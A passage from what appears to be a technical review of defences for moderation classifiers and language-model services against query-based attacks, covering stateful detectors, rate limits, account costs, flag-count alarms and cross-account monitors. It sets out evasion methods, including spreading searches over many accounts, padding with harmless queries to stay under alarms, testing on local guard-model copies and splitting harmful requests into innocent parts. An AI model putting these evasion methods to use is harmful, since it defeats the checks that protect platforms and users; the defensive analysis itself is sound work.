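| Trained against this defence | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Frozen | Retrained against this attack | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested the fixed threshold with standard attacks would have reported a success rate of at most 7%. With suitable learned settings, the same attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time. BAGS initially seemed almost harmless even without a defence, so its initial failure was poor evidence of how dangerous it could become.

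The zeros in the last row have the same weakness, since they show only that the defence can stop an attack that is no longer learning. OARS with HopSkipJump succeeded 50% of the time against a defence trained on the researchers' own attack. The rate fell to 5% only after they retrained the defence against OARS. An operator would therefore need to anticipate the attack or keep retraining. On handwritten digits, however, the defence stopped OARS without retraining.

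The trained defence took about 8 milliseconds to answer a query. Half of the queries in the main tests came from the attacker, a far higher share than most services would receive, so those tests do not show how often the defence would mislead legitimate users in ordinary traffic.

### Counter-Samples: a defence without a query store

A service can also interfere with a search without recording any queries. In *Counter-Samples* (2025), the service calculates a modified version of each input, designed to work against the attacker's goal, and classifies that instead. Splitting the search among accounts or waiting for a reset doesn't help the attacker, but the service must do extra computation for every query. Across ten attacks, an average of 74.7% of attempts failed on ImageNet and 67.7% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on legitimate inputs fell by less than 1%. The developers report that the defence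 also withstood attacks designed to bypass it. Outside tests are as necessary for such claims as for those about stateful detectors. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Luo and Guo (2026) found that adaptive attacks could bypass a leading defence that alters the service's outputs.

### Which results come from independent tests

Of these redesigns, QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet have faced attacks by people other than their developers, all in the study by Ali and colleagues. That study confirmed that OARS does poorly against QPA and AdvQDet, but found other attacks that did much better. The attacker had confidence scores throughout, so the study does not show how well the detectors would work on a service that returns only labels.

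The results for the two-phase detector, the learned defence and Counter-Samples come from their developers' own tests, as does the evidence for random cropping, which Ali and colleagues tested mainly against their own attack. The evidence for the two-phase detector is the weakest of these, because its developers tested adaptive attacks on few images and only against its first phase. Its resistance to OARS is also a poor guide to how well it would resist an attack designed for it. AdvQDet stopped OARS completely, but DazzlePatch still evaded it on 39% of the photographs.

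## Rate limits, fees and the cost of accounts

Rate limits and fees can also make a search slower or more expensive, even if the operator doesn't detect it. They apply to customers as well as attackers, so they work best when a search needs far more queries than a customer does.

### What a rate limit does to a search

If a search needs Q queries and the attacker has A accounts, each limited to L queries per unit of time, then

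time = Q / (A · L)

With OARS, the NES attack needed about 1,540 queries to defeat Blacklight on CIFAR-10. At 1,800 queries a minute, one account could send them in 51 seconds. At one query a second it would take about 26 minutes, and at 100 a day it would take 15.4 days. Ten accounts would cut each of these times to a tenth, so a limit of 100 queries a day per account would delay the attacker by only about a day and a half.

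To make the same search take ten accounts 30 days, the operator would have to limit each account to about five queries a day. That might be acceptable on a site where people post a few pictures a week, but not for a company that sends all its users' messages to a moderation endpoint. No practical limit would stop the shortest searches. Even at five queries a day each, ten accounts could send the 20 or so queries in Liu and colleagues' attack in one day.

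A rate limit also caps the storage that a per-account detector needs. Chen and colleagues calculated the storage for Google's Cloud Vision, an image-analysis service that allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that rate, a user would send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. The detector's descriptions of those queries would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about $0.14 a month to store. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the descriptions would fill only about 0.2 megabytes over the same 100 hours.

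However, a very low limit can disable that detector, because an account that sends fewer than 12 queries a day never has the required 50 queries in a store that covers 100 hours.

### Limits and prices on commercial services

OpenAI currently allows accounts on its free tier to send its moderation endpoint 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day. It also caps them at 10,000 tokens a minute, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. With messages of up to 40 tokens, an account reaches the per-minute request limit first. With 200 tokens per message, the token limit would allow only 50 requests a minute, and 1,540 queries would take 31 minutes instead of six.

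The table applies the formula to one account on this endpoint, assuming short messages, and to one on Google Cloud Vision at its 2019 limit and price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The query counts come from attacks on image classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to attacks on text classifiers.

| Search | OpenAI, free tier | Google, 2019 | Google's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 queries (Liu and colleagues' attack) | 5 seconds | under 1 second | $0.03 |
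| 1,540 queries (NES with OARS, CIFAR-10) | 6 minutes | 51 seconds | $2.31 |
| 27,620 queries (HopSkipJump with OARS, ImageNet) | 5.5 days | 15 minutes | $41 |
| 325,200 queries (unmodified NES, 2019 test) | 65 days | 3 hours | $488 |

OpenAI's daily limit would therefore delay only the longer searches. This is not surprising, since one purpose OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives for such limits is a smooth and consistent experience for all users, which requires sharing capacity.

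Even so, the limits can be too low for legitimate customers. In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complains of a limit of 10,000 moderation requests a day and asks for about ten times as many. At 100,000 a day, the developer would match the total of the 1,540-query search every 22 minutes. The developer offers to pay for a higher limit but can't tell from the documentation whether paying would raise it. OpenAI's limits generally rise with an account's usage and spending. This lets an operator keep new accounts on a low limit without restricting established customers, although an attacker can build up an account's history before starting a search.

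According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, API users pay nothing for moderation requests, so an attacker there needs only time and accounts. A per-query fee is a weak deterrent because it rises with volume, and an attack can need far fewer queries than a large customer sends. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the 1,540-query search costs $2.31, while a customer who checks a million images a day pays $1,500 a day. Doubling the price would add $2.31 to the attacker's costs and $1,500 a day to the customer's.

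### Why the published cost estimates differ

Researchers' estimates of what an attacker needs to defeat a stateful defence range from less than a dollar to several years of waiting. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers made different assumptions about how an attacker would deal with detection.

Chen and colleagues imagined an attacker who has a single account, never wants to be caught, and somehow knows in advance which queries would trigger the detector. One of the two kinds of query store they considered keeps each query for t hours, so the attacker can wait for it to empty before each query that would trigger a detection. An attack that would otherwise trigger d detections then takes about d · t hours. Their best attack triggered 97 detections, so with a 100-hour store it would take about 9,700 hours, or just over 13 months.

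If the store instead keeps the last N queries, the attacker doesn't have to wait, because sending N unrelated images pushes the old queries out. The attack then needs about d · N queries in total. With N = 10,000, that is 970,000 queries, which would cost about $1,500 at Google's 2019 price, compared with about $20 for an attack on the undefended classifier.

At Google's limit of 1,800 queries a minute, the attacker could send all 970,000 in about nine hours. With the second store, the attacker therefore pays $1,500 instead of waiting a year. On a free endpoint with a limit of 5,000 queries a day, the attacker would pay nothing but would need 194 days. An operator who stores a fixed number of queries thus depends on a fee or a rate limit to make clearing the store expensive or slow.

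Both calculations also depend on the number of detections, which has fallen since 2019. Against the same detector, Feng and colleagues used up 21 accounts with HopSkipJump and two with Square. If each account counts as one detection, the formulas give about three months or $315 for HopSkipJump, and about eight days or $30 for Square.

Li and colleagues made a similar calculation for Blacklight. Their attacker stops at every rejection and continues after the next daily reset. More accounts would not help against a service-wide store. Of the five attacks they ran this way on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump was the fastest. It needed 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets on average, or about three years. Almost every query led to a rejection, so the attacker received little more than one answer a day. The label-only form of NES needed 65,837 resets, or about 180 years.

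These attackers did nothing to make their queries less similar. With OARS, HopSkipJump's successful attacks against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 took an average of 1,615 queries. One account could send that many in under a minute at Google's 2019 limit. The three-year estimate was reasonable for the attacks of the time, but it is a poor guide to how long an attacker who can avoid most of the rejections would need.

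Feng and colleagues therefore counted only the fees for extra queries. In 2023, Clarifai, Google and Microsoft typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At those prices, the extra queries that NES needed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, about 640, cost between $0.64 and $0.96. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. These amounts exclude the queries used to choose the attack's settings, which would add only $1 to $1.50 for each dataset. More importantly, they exclude any penalty for causing rejections.

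### Why blocked queries cost more than allowed ones

All these estimates charge the same fee for every query. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for services that screen content. A user can post thousands of ordinary photographs without consequences, but someone who repeatedly posts pictures that the classifier blocks may lose the account. They write the attacker's cost as

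cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_blocked · c_blocked

Here c₀ is the cost of sending any query, and c_blocked is the additional cost when the classifier flags the content as breaking the policy. A block depends on what the query contains, whereas a collision depends on whether the query resembles an earlier one.

Most searches produce many blocks because the attacker starts with an image that the classifier blocks and has to test points on both sides of the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by treating each image's original label as the prohibited one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to shrink the change to the image below a set size. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in many random directions, while RayS tries changes to rectangular parts of the image.

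| Attack | All queries | Blocked queries | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

RayS used a different measure of size, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the others.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to cause fewer blocks. Repeatedly halving an interval locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the interval in about ten queries, of which about five are blocked. The attacker can instead start on the allowed side and move towards the original image in small steps, stopping at the first block. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is blocked. The paper's title refers to an equivalent puzzle, in which someone with one egg must find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking. An attacker who accepts two blocks, like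 someone with two eggs, can take large steps first and small ones afterwards, which reduces the 1,000 queries to about 63.

The redesigned RayS attack caused fewer than half as many blocks as the original and sent 2.1 to 3.4 times as many allowed queries. Redesigning HopSkipJump reduced its blocks by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and increased its allowed queries by a factor of 350 to 1,400. The HopSkipJump redesign is worthwhile only if a block costs the attacker roughly a thousand times as much as an allowed query.

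Debenedetti and colleagues think the ratio of allowed to blocked queries on social media may be that high. In October 2023, Meta's policy was to stop a user from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, with further measures up to closing the account. Facebook users could put up to 1,000 photographs in one album. From these rules and similar ones at Twitter, the researchers estimated that one account can send 1,000 to 10,000 times as many allowed queries as blocked ones. They call this an educated guess because platforms publish little about how their filters work.

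Comparing attacks by total queries can therefore rank them wrongly. OPT needs more than five times as many queries as HopSkipJump, but the redesigned OPT causes 686 blocks, compared with 953 for the standard HopSkipJump. Attacks that use confidence scores may look cheaper than they are, because they usually start from the original image and stay on the blocked side until they succeed. The Square attack with OARS averaged 218 queries against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, which would cost about $0.33 in fees. If nearly all of those queries were blocked and each account lasted for seven blocks, the attacker would need about 31 accounts.

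The researchers also tested RayS on a commercial detector of nudity and adult content, using 200 images. The detector was harder to fool than the research models, and the changes to the images were visible. To reach the same size of change, the original attack needed 225 queries, with 172 blocked, and the redesigned attack needed 311, with 79 blocked. Under a rule like Meta's, with a new account after every seven blocks, the original attack would need 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. An attacker who waited out the one-day restrictions could use fewer.

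The detector had no such rule. It charged the same for every query because its customers are expected to send prohibited content. The same is true of any moderation endpoint that developers use to screen other people's posts. If a social platform relies on an endpoint that anyone can query, an attacker could search for errors there, where blocks have no consequences, and post only the finished image on the platform.

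Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against stateful defences. A search that approaches the boundary in a thousand small steps sends many nearly identical queries, which a similarity detector is designed to flag. Penalties for blocked queries and a service-wide query store might work well together, because an attacker who avoids one becomes more exposed to the other.

### The price of an account

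The number of accounts matters only if accounts cost something, and none of these studies measured the price of an account. Li and colleagues cite measurement studies that found Sybil accounts were common in online attacks, and Debenedetti and colleagues cite a press article about a market in Facebook accounts.

Even without a measured price for accounts, an operator can calculate the price at which a search would cost a given total. The table shows the price per account at which the accounts for one successful search would cost $100.

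| Attack and penalty | Accounts per success | Price per account |
|---|---|---|
| Square, 2019 detector | 2 | $50 |
| Redesigned RayS, seven blocks per account | 12 | $8.33 |
| HopSkipJump, 2019 detector | 21 | $4.76 |
| RayS, seven blocks per account | 25 | $4 |
| Best attack of 2019, 2019 detector | 97 | $1.03 |

The price of an account also affects which method an attacker would choose. Clearing a store of 10,000 queries costs $15 at Google's 2019 price, so an attacker who can buy an account for less would switch accounts instead. That makes the $1,500 estimate an upper limit. For RayS, the redesigned attack costs about 13 cents more in fees but needs 13 fewer accounts, so it is cheaper overall if an account costs more than about one cent.

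### Slowing, identity checks and bans

Banning an account after one detection forces an attacker to use the most accounts, but it also harms the most customers. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, and with independent flags, a customer who sends 1,000 legitimate queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.008% chance, or one in 12,000, of seven or more. An operator who acts at the seventh flag, as Meta does at the seventh violation, would spare almost all such customers.

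However, the count has to expire or account for volume. A customer who sent 10,000 queries would have an 87% chance of reaching seven flags. At Blacklight's false positive rate on face videos, a customer would reach seven flags after about 400 frames.

Waiting for the seventh flag also helps the attacker if the service keeps answering in the meantime. Against the 2019 detector, each account could send about 357 queries instead of 51, and the unmodified Boundary Attack would need about 41 accounts instead of 288. This is less of a problem if the service rejects every colliding query immediately and uses the count only to decide what happens to the account.

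Such a count would also make OARS use up more accounts while finding a safe spacing. In Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, NES tried ten spacings for its samples, with 20 queries at each. A spacing that is much too small would cause close to 20 rejections, enough to use up nearly three accounts at seven rejections each. If the attacker instead abandoned each spacing at its first rejection, the ten trials would cause at most ten rejections and use up at most one account. The penalty would therefore probably hinder the published attack more than a version designed to limit rejections.

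When an account reaches the limit, the operator can slow it down instead of closing it. At 100 queries a day, the rest of a 1,540-query search would take as much as two weeks, and a customer slowed by mistake could keep using the service while appealing. But an attacker with a spare account would switch to it. Slowing is therefore most useful where accounts are expensive or new accounts also start with a low limit.

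An identity check can make it harder for an attacker to switch accounts. If the operator asks for a phone number or payment card only after repeated rejections, most customers never see the request, but an attacker needs a new number or card for each account that reaches that point. This works only if the operator refuses numbers and cards that have been used before, which requires some linking of accounts. If the rejections continue after the check, the operator can ban the account.

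These responses all act on the account holder, who may not be the attacker. When a forum sends its users' posts to a moderation endpoint, all the queries come from the forum's account. Slowing or closing that account would punish the forum and all its users for one person's search. The endpoint's operator would need the forum to attach a separate identifier to each user's queries, or the forum would have to apply the limits itself.

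## Text moderation endpoints: what carries over from images

Almost all the evidence so far concerns images, but many moderation endpoints mainly check text. A stateful defence for text can have the same parts as one for images, including a query store and a similarity threshold, but it needs a different similarity measure. Similar queries are also weaker evidence of a search for errors when the queries are text than when they are images. The operator can also count how many queries the classifier flags, since a search usually triggers some flags and counting them doesn't require comparing texts.

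### Measuring how similar two texts are

Suppose a spammer sends "Buy cheap watches from our shop today" and then tries the same message with "store" in place of "shop". A detector can look for shared substrings by cutting each message into overlapping runs of three words and comparing the two sets:

similarity = (runs found in both texts) / (runs found in either text)

Each message has five runs. The two messages share three runs and have seven different runs between them, so their similarity is 3/7, or 43%. Blacklight compares images in a similar way, using hashes of overlapping windows.

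Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Changing "shop" to "store" takes three. Misspellings and extra spaces break up runs of words but add little to the edit distance. The measure works poorly for reordered text, because moving a sentence from the start of a message to the end produces a large distance.

Neither measure recognises a paraphrase. "Our shop has low-priced watches on sale" has no three-word run in common with the original. For this, a detector needs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates from texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The usual comparison between two embeddings a and b is

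cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the texts, equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. A paraphrase of an advertisement for cheap watches would probably score high against the original, but so might a complaint from someone who keeps receiving such advertisements, because it concerns the same subject.

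### Why similar texts are weaker evidence

An attacker who alters an image must stay within a distance ε of the original picture. A spammer selling watches can use any wording that gets the offer across, and there is no numerical limit beyond which a text loses that meaning. The spammer can therefore drop one wording and continue from an unrelated one. They can also learn from one message that the classifier overlooks a certain misspelling, then use it in others.

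There is some evidence that an attacker can reword a text heavily without losing its effect. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts, texts meant to make a language model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse, on six models that anyone can download. Without a defence, 13.3% of attempts succeeded. One of the defences they tested rewrote each prompt in seven ways that kept its meaning and took a majority vote over the results, and 16% of attempts still succeeded. However, these prompts targeted the language models themselves, not a separate moderation classifier, and two of the six models accounted for nearly all the successes.

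Varying the text widely between queries makes a search less efficient. If two queries differ in every word and receive different verdicts, the attacker can't tell which change mattered. Most published attacks therefore change a word or two at a time, and a similarity detector can at least force attackers to stop making such small changes.

False positives are probably the bigger problem. Consider two notices from a delivery company:

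- Your parcel 4471 is ready for collection at our shop until Friday
- Your parcel 9023 is ready for collection at our shop until Monday

They share six of 14 three-word runs, which is again 3/7. A threshold that catches the spammer's second query would also catch the second parcel notice. Ordinary traffic contains many such texts, including form letters, greetings, forwarded jokes and messages that someone resends after correcting a typo. Some applications also send the whole conversation for checking after each new message, so every query contains the one before it.

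The operator can return the earlier verdict for exact copies, as with images. For templates, the detector could ignore runs of words that many unrelated accounts send. The two parcel notices would then have little in common, but the detector would miss a search that starts from a widely copied text.

### Tests on film reviews

The few published tests of a similarity detector on text used Blacklight and film reviews from IMDB. The text version of Blacklight replaces each word with its embedding, rounds the numbers and hashes windows of them, as the image version does with pixels. A close synonym's embedding can round to the same numbers and leave a hash unchanged.

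One of their three attacks was TextFooler, which first removes one word at a time and queries the classifier after each removal to find the words that matter most to the verdict. It then tries synonyms for those words until the verdict changes. It always succeeded against an undefended classifier, taking 669 queries on average. Blacklight rejected TextFooler's second query, caught 99.7% of its queries overall and stopped every attempt. The other two attacks did no better. The false positive rate was 0.49%, compared with less than 0.1% in the main image tests, even though film reviews by different people should overlap less than most messages do.

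Feng and colleagues repeated the TextFooler test on 100 samples and confirmed the result. The success rate fell from 100% to 0%, though zero successes in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The length of the reviews helps the detector. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) gives an average of 215 words for IMDB reviews. A review of that length has 213 three-word runs, and removing one word from the middle leaves 210 of them intact. Removing "from" in the watch advertisement leaves only two of its five runs intact. Many comments and chat messages are as short as the advertisement, so Blacklight would probably detect fewer searches there, or need a threshold that produces more false positives.

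Feng and colleagues also made a preliminary version of OARS for text. It uses the service's rejections to find the edit distance at which queries no longer collide, then inserts and removes spaces and words until each query is that far from the original. This attack succeeded in 78% of attempts. It changed 20% of the words on average, or about 43 words in a typical review, compared with about 10% for the attacks that Rusert and Srinivasan tested. Since edit distance doesn't measure meaning, some of the successful texts may have been hard to read, and spam that recipients can't understand is useless to the spammer. The 78% therefore probably overstates the practical danger of this version, which Feng and colleagues left for others to improve.

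### Counting flags

When a moderation classifier flags a query as breaking the policy, that flag is another signal. Microsoft uses such flags in abuse monitoring for its Azure OpenAI Service. Classifiers look for harmful content in users' prompts and the model's answers, and their results help a system detect recurring patterns.

A sequential likelihood-ratio test is one way to decide when an account has too many flags. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of queries from legitimate accounts and 5% of queries from an account that is searching for errors. After each query, the operator calculates how many times more likely the account's record would be if the account were searching:

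ratio = (0.05/0.005)ᶠ · (0.95/0.995)ⁿ⁻ᶠ

Here n is the number of queries and f is the number of flags. The ratio starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 10, and each query without a flag multiplies it by about 0.955, so about 50 unflagged queries cancel one flag. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 1,000. The table shows how early each flag must come to set off the alarm.

| Flag | Latest query at which it triggers the alarm |
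|---|---|
| Third | 3 |
| Fourth | 53 |
| Fifth | 104 |
| Sixth | 155 |

The average time to detection is easier to calculate with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A flag adds ln 10 ≈ 2.303 to the log of the ratio, and an unflagged query subtracts about 0.046. For a searching account, the average change per query is 0.05 · 2.303 − 0.95 · 0.046 ≈ 0.071. Reaching the threshold of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.908 would therefore take about 6.908/0.071 ≈ 97 queries. The true average is closer to 110, because the ratio rises in jumps and usually overshoots 1,000.

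At most 0.1% of legitimate accounts will ever trigger the alarm, however many queries they send, whereas a service that bans at the first flag has no such limit. Each query multiplies a legitimate account's ratio by an average of 0.005 · 10 + 0.995 · (0.95/0.995) = 1, so the average ratio stays at 1, even if the operator stops updating an account's ratio once the alarm sounds. If more than one legitimate account in 1,000 reached a ratio of 1,000, those accounts alone would raise the average above 1.

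The 5% figure may be too low for a careless attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the classifier blocked between 51% and 84% of the queries in four standard image attacks. If the classifier flagged half of an account's queries, the alarm would trigger after about eight queries.

The guarantee for legitimate accounts holds only if the classifier flags 0.5% of their queries and the flags are independent. A support group for abuse victims might have 3% of its messages flagged, which would trigger the alarm after about 300 queries on average. A company that screens other people's posts will also have a higher rate, because it uses the endpoint to find prohibited ones. The operator would need to estimate a normal rate for each customer or type of customer. Flags are not independent when someone resends a blocked message. A new user whose first three queries are the same blocked message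 would trigger the alarm, so the operator should count identical texts once.

Attackers can also lower their flag rate by sending four harmless messages for every search query. The rate then falls from 5% to 1%, and only about 2% of such accounts would ever trigger the alarm. This takes five times as many queries, so a rate limit would slow the search. Attackers can instead spread the search over many accounts, which takes no extra queries. If an attacker splits 1,000 queries evenly across 100 accounts, the search causes about 50 flags in total, but there is only about an 11% chance that any account triggers the alarm. The operator would have to link the accounts to add up their flags.

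### When the flags do not add up

An account with a long clean history is another weak point. After 1,000 legitimate queries, the logarithm of the ratio averages about −35. If an attacker then takes over the account, the search can run for nearly 600 queries on average before the alarm sounds. An operator can prevent this by never letting the running total fall below zero:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

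Here ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for query i alone, and G is the running total, which starts at zero. The operator gives up the 0.1% guarantee in return, because an account whose total keeps resetting to zero will eventually trigger a false alarm. With the threshold at ln 1,000, the only guarantee is that this takes at least 1,000 queries on average.

Pratap and colleagues tested this rule on 6,000 conversations with the same six models. In each conversation, the attacker divided a harmful request into four messages that looked innocent on their own. The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor missed 87.9% of them. It raised alarms in 15.1% of the conversations where the attack failed. Pratap and colleagues count these alarms as false positives, but all 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, so the figure is a poor guide to how often legitimate users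 would set off the monitor.

The monitor's alarm rate had little relation to how often the attacks succeeded. Attacks on DeepSeek's model succeeded in 75.7% of conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 12.7%. Attacks on Google's Gemma succeeded in 21.0%, and the monitor raised an alarm in 26.8%.

The rule works only if attack messages score higher on average than ordinary ones (5% versus 0.5% in the illustration). If the classifier flagged queries from an account searching for errors as rarely as everyone else's, the ratio would tend to fall, and lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

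The audit is only indirect evidence of how flag counting would perform against a search, because four messages give the monitor much less to work with than a hundred queries. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on a different set of attacks, but they had not specified how to add up evidence across messages, so Pratap and colleagues chose the running total themselves. Messages were scored by keywords in half of the conversations and by a language model in the other half. The published totals combine the two methods, one of which may have performed much better than the other.

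Automated searches seem to attract flags. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that one such search defeated the classifiers protecting deployed language models but drew many flags before succeeding. Operators therefore need to monitor batches of interactions as well as single ones.

### Many users behind one key

Counting flags per account works poorly when a company sends all its users' messages with one API key, the code that identifies the company to the provider.

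Suppose a forum sends 10,000 messages a day, of which the classifier flags 50, and one user adds 100 queries that search for the classifier's errors, of which it flags five. The forum's flag rate rises from 0.50% to 0.54%. The daily total normally varies by about seven flags in either direction, so nobody would notice five more. If the forum attaches a separate identifier to each user's messages, the provider can count that user's five flags in 100 queries separately. They give a ratio of about 1,230, which triggers the alarm. The identifier can be a code that the forum calculates from the username, so the provider doesn't have to learn who the person is.

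The provider has to trust the forum to assign these identifiers honestly. An attacker who holds the key can invent a new identifier for every query, so that each record contains only one query. The provider therefore also needs a record for the whole key, with a normal flag rate suited to that customer. A forum user can also open several accounts, which the forum can prevent more easily than the provider can.

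### Agreements not to keep queries

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a setting under which the company doesn't retain eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. This setting and another, Modified Abuse Monitoring, both keep customers' content out of the abuse-monitoring logs on all of OpenAI's API endpoints, except for images and files in rare cases. OpenAI therefore can't use those logs to compare these customers' new messages with the text of earlier ones.

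Storing hashes instead of text gives only limited privacy. Anyone who obtained the hashes and the secret salt could try every three-word run from a vocabulary of 10,000 common words. There are about a trillion such runs, and a fast graphics processor could try them all in minutes. Recovering a photograph from Blacklight's fingerprint is much harder, because a window of pixels has far more possible values. A running likelihood ratio reveals less than the text hashes do, since it is a single number, but whether the provider may keep even that depends on the terms of the agreement.

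In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately. It announced Private Safety Processing, which it says will strengthen safeguards across interactions without ending zero data retention. OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September and to publish a technical paper. Until outside researchers can examine the design, there is no independent evidence of how well it would detect a search for a classifier's errors. OpenAI already makes one exception to zero retention for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps because it must report them by law.

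### Searching a downloaded classifier

Rusert and Srinivasan think current text attacks are practical only if the attacker searches on a local copy of the classifier. A website could easily recognise hundreds or thousands of queries that differ by a word, so they expect a sensible attacker to submit only the finished text. Searching locally is easy when a service uses an unmodified guard model that the attacker can also run. Pratap and colleagues, for example, ran Llama Guard 3 to judge the results of their own attacks.

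In one of Rusert and Srinivasan's tests, TextFooler's changes to film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy at judging them positive or negative from 91% to 1%. The attacker had an exact copy of the website's classifier, which is the best case for an attack. If the service has trained its own classifier further or combined it with others, some texts that fool the copy will fail, and the attacker may need a few queries to the service to find one that works. A stateful defence would have only those few queries to examine.

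Because the attacker searches elsewhere, the service needs a defence that works on a single text. Rusert and Srinivasan propose one called Sample Shielding. It draws 100 random samples from a message, each containing 30% of its words or sentences, classifies them separately and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has changed only a tenth of the words, many samples contain too few of the changes to mislead the classifier. In the test with film reviews, this raised accuracy under attack from 1% to 78%.

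An attacker who knew about the defence did worse. Across three datasets and three classifiers, the attack success rate was at most 10% in all but one case, because the random samples made the answers an unreliable guide for the search. To save time, that experiment used only 100 texts from each dataset and 30 samples per text.

Sample Shielding requires the service to run the classifier up to 100 times per message instead of once, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by as much as seven percentage points. The sampling method matters for short texts. On news items averaging 43 words, sampling whole sentences restored one classifier's accuracy from 0.4% to only 13%, while sampling words restored it to 77%. The defence also relies on attackers leaving most of the text unchanged, and a spammer who writes a message from scratch has no reason to do that.

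## Monitoring across many accounts of language-model services

An attacker with many Sybil accounts can keep each account's record short and unremarkable, so the operator has to work out which accounts belong together. Most research on this problem concerns language-model services and a different attack, called a decomposition attack. The attacker splits a harmful task that the model would refuse into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers elsewhere. The attack doesn't depend on a classifier's errors, because each request is acceptable by itself.

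The detection rates from this research therefore don't apply directly to a search for misclassified inputs, but they do show how well an operator can connect activity that an attacker has spread over many accounts. The queries in a search should be easier to connect than the parts of a split task, since the queries usually resemble one another and the parts of a task can concern different things.

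### What a user's history adds

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for defences that keep a record of each user. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions on biology and computer security, and kept those that well-guarded models refused, weaker unguarded models got wrong, and several strong models answered in the same way. About 1% met all three conditions, including 50 on biology. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. An attack that split the questions into parts found the right answer 50.6% of the time.

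They then tested whether a classifier could distinguish the parts of these questions from the parts of biology questions that models answer without objection. They measured this with the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

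Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of only 0.60 on single parts of split questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

A classifier that reads a user's most recent queries together has more information than one that reads each query alone, but an attacker can send harmless queries until the classifier no longer sees the revealing ones. Brown and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious queries, however old they were. A classifier read those 30 and labelled the user harmful or harmless, and the service would deny all further requests from users labelled harmful. In tests with simulated histories of 10 to 400 queries, this raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained guard model and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general model.

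Mixing in harmless queries still increased false positives considerably. One likely reason is that legitimate users with long histories also accumulate suspicious-looking queries. The defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one account.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much a monitor gains from seeing the earlier messages in a single conversation. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. On split tasks, each of the nine language models tested both ways had an AUC 0.033 to 0.089 higher when it saw the whole conversation than when it saw only the current message. Google's Gemma 4, for example, had an AUC of 0.961 with history and 0.909 without it. This means that, given one harmful and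 one harmless example, it ranked them wrongly about 4% of the time with history and 9% without.

History probably accounts for only part of that difference, because the two monitors also received different instructions. One rated the intent of all the tasks together, and the other rated the agent's current action. A third monitor received the whole conversation but rated only the current action. It outperformed the monitor without history by 0.023 to 0.066, which is a fairer estimate of what history adds.

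A monitor with a high AUC can also produce many false positives. Pramod and colleagues allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. When they tried a limit of 2%, Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of its six main tests.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that connects requests across accounts. The simulated attacker split computer-security exercises among agents on separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's transcript at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false positive rates.

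The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A neural network turns the same text into an embedding, and the monitor compares it with the centre of each existing group of requests. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if no group is close enough.
3. The group stores its most suspicious requests and discards duplicates.
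4. If the new request or the group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

A group qualifies for the fourth step when its highest scores add up to more than a set total and enough of them are individually high. Suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger a review, and a group needs a total of 2. Five accounts that each send a related request with a score of 0.45 would not trigger a review separately, but together their scores total 2.25.

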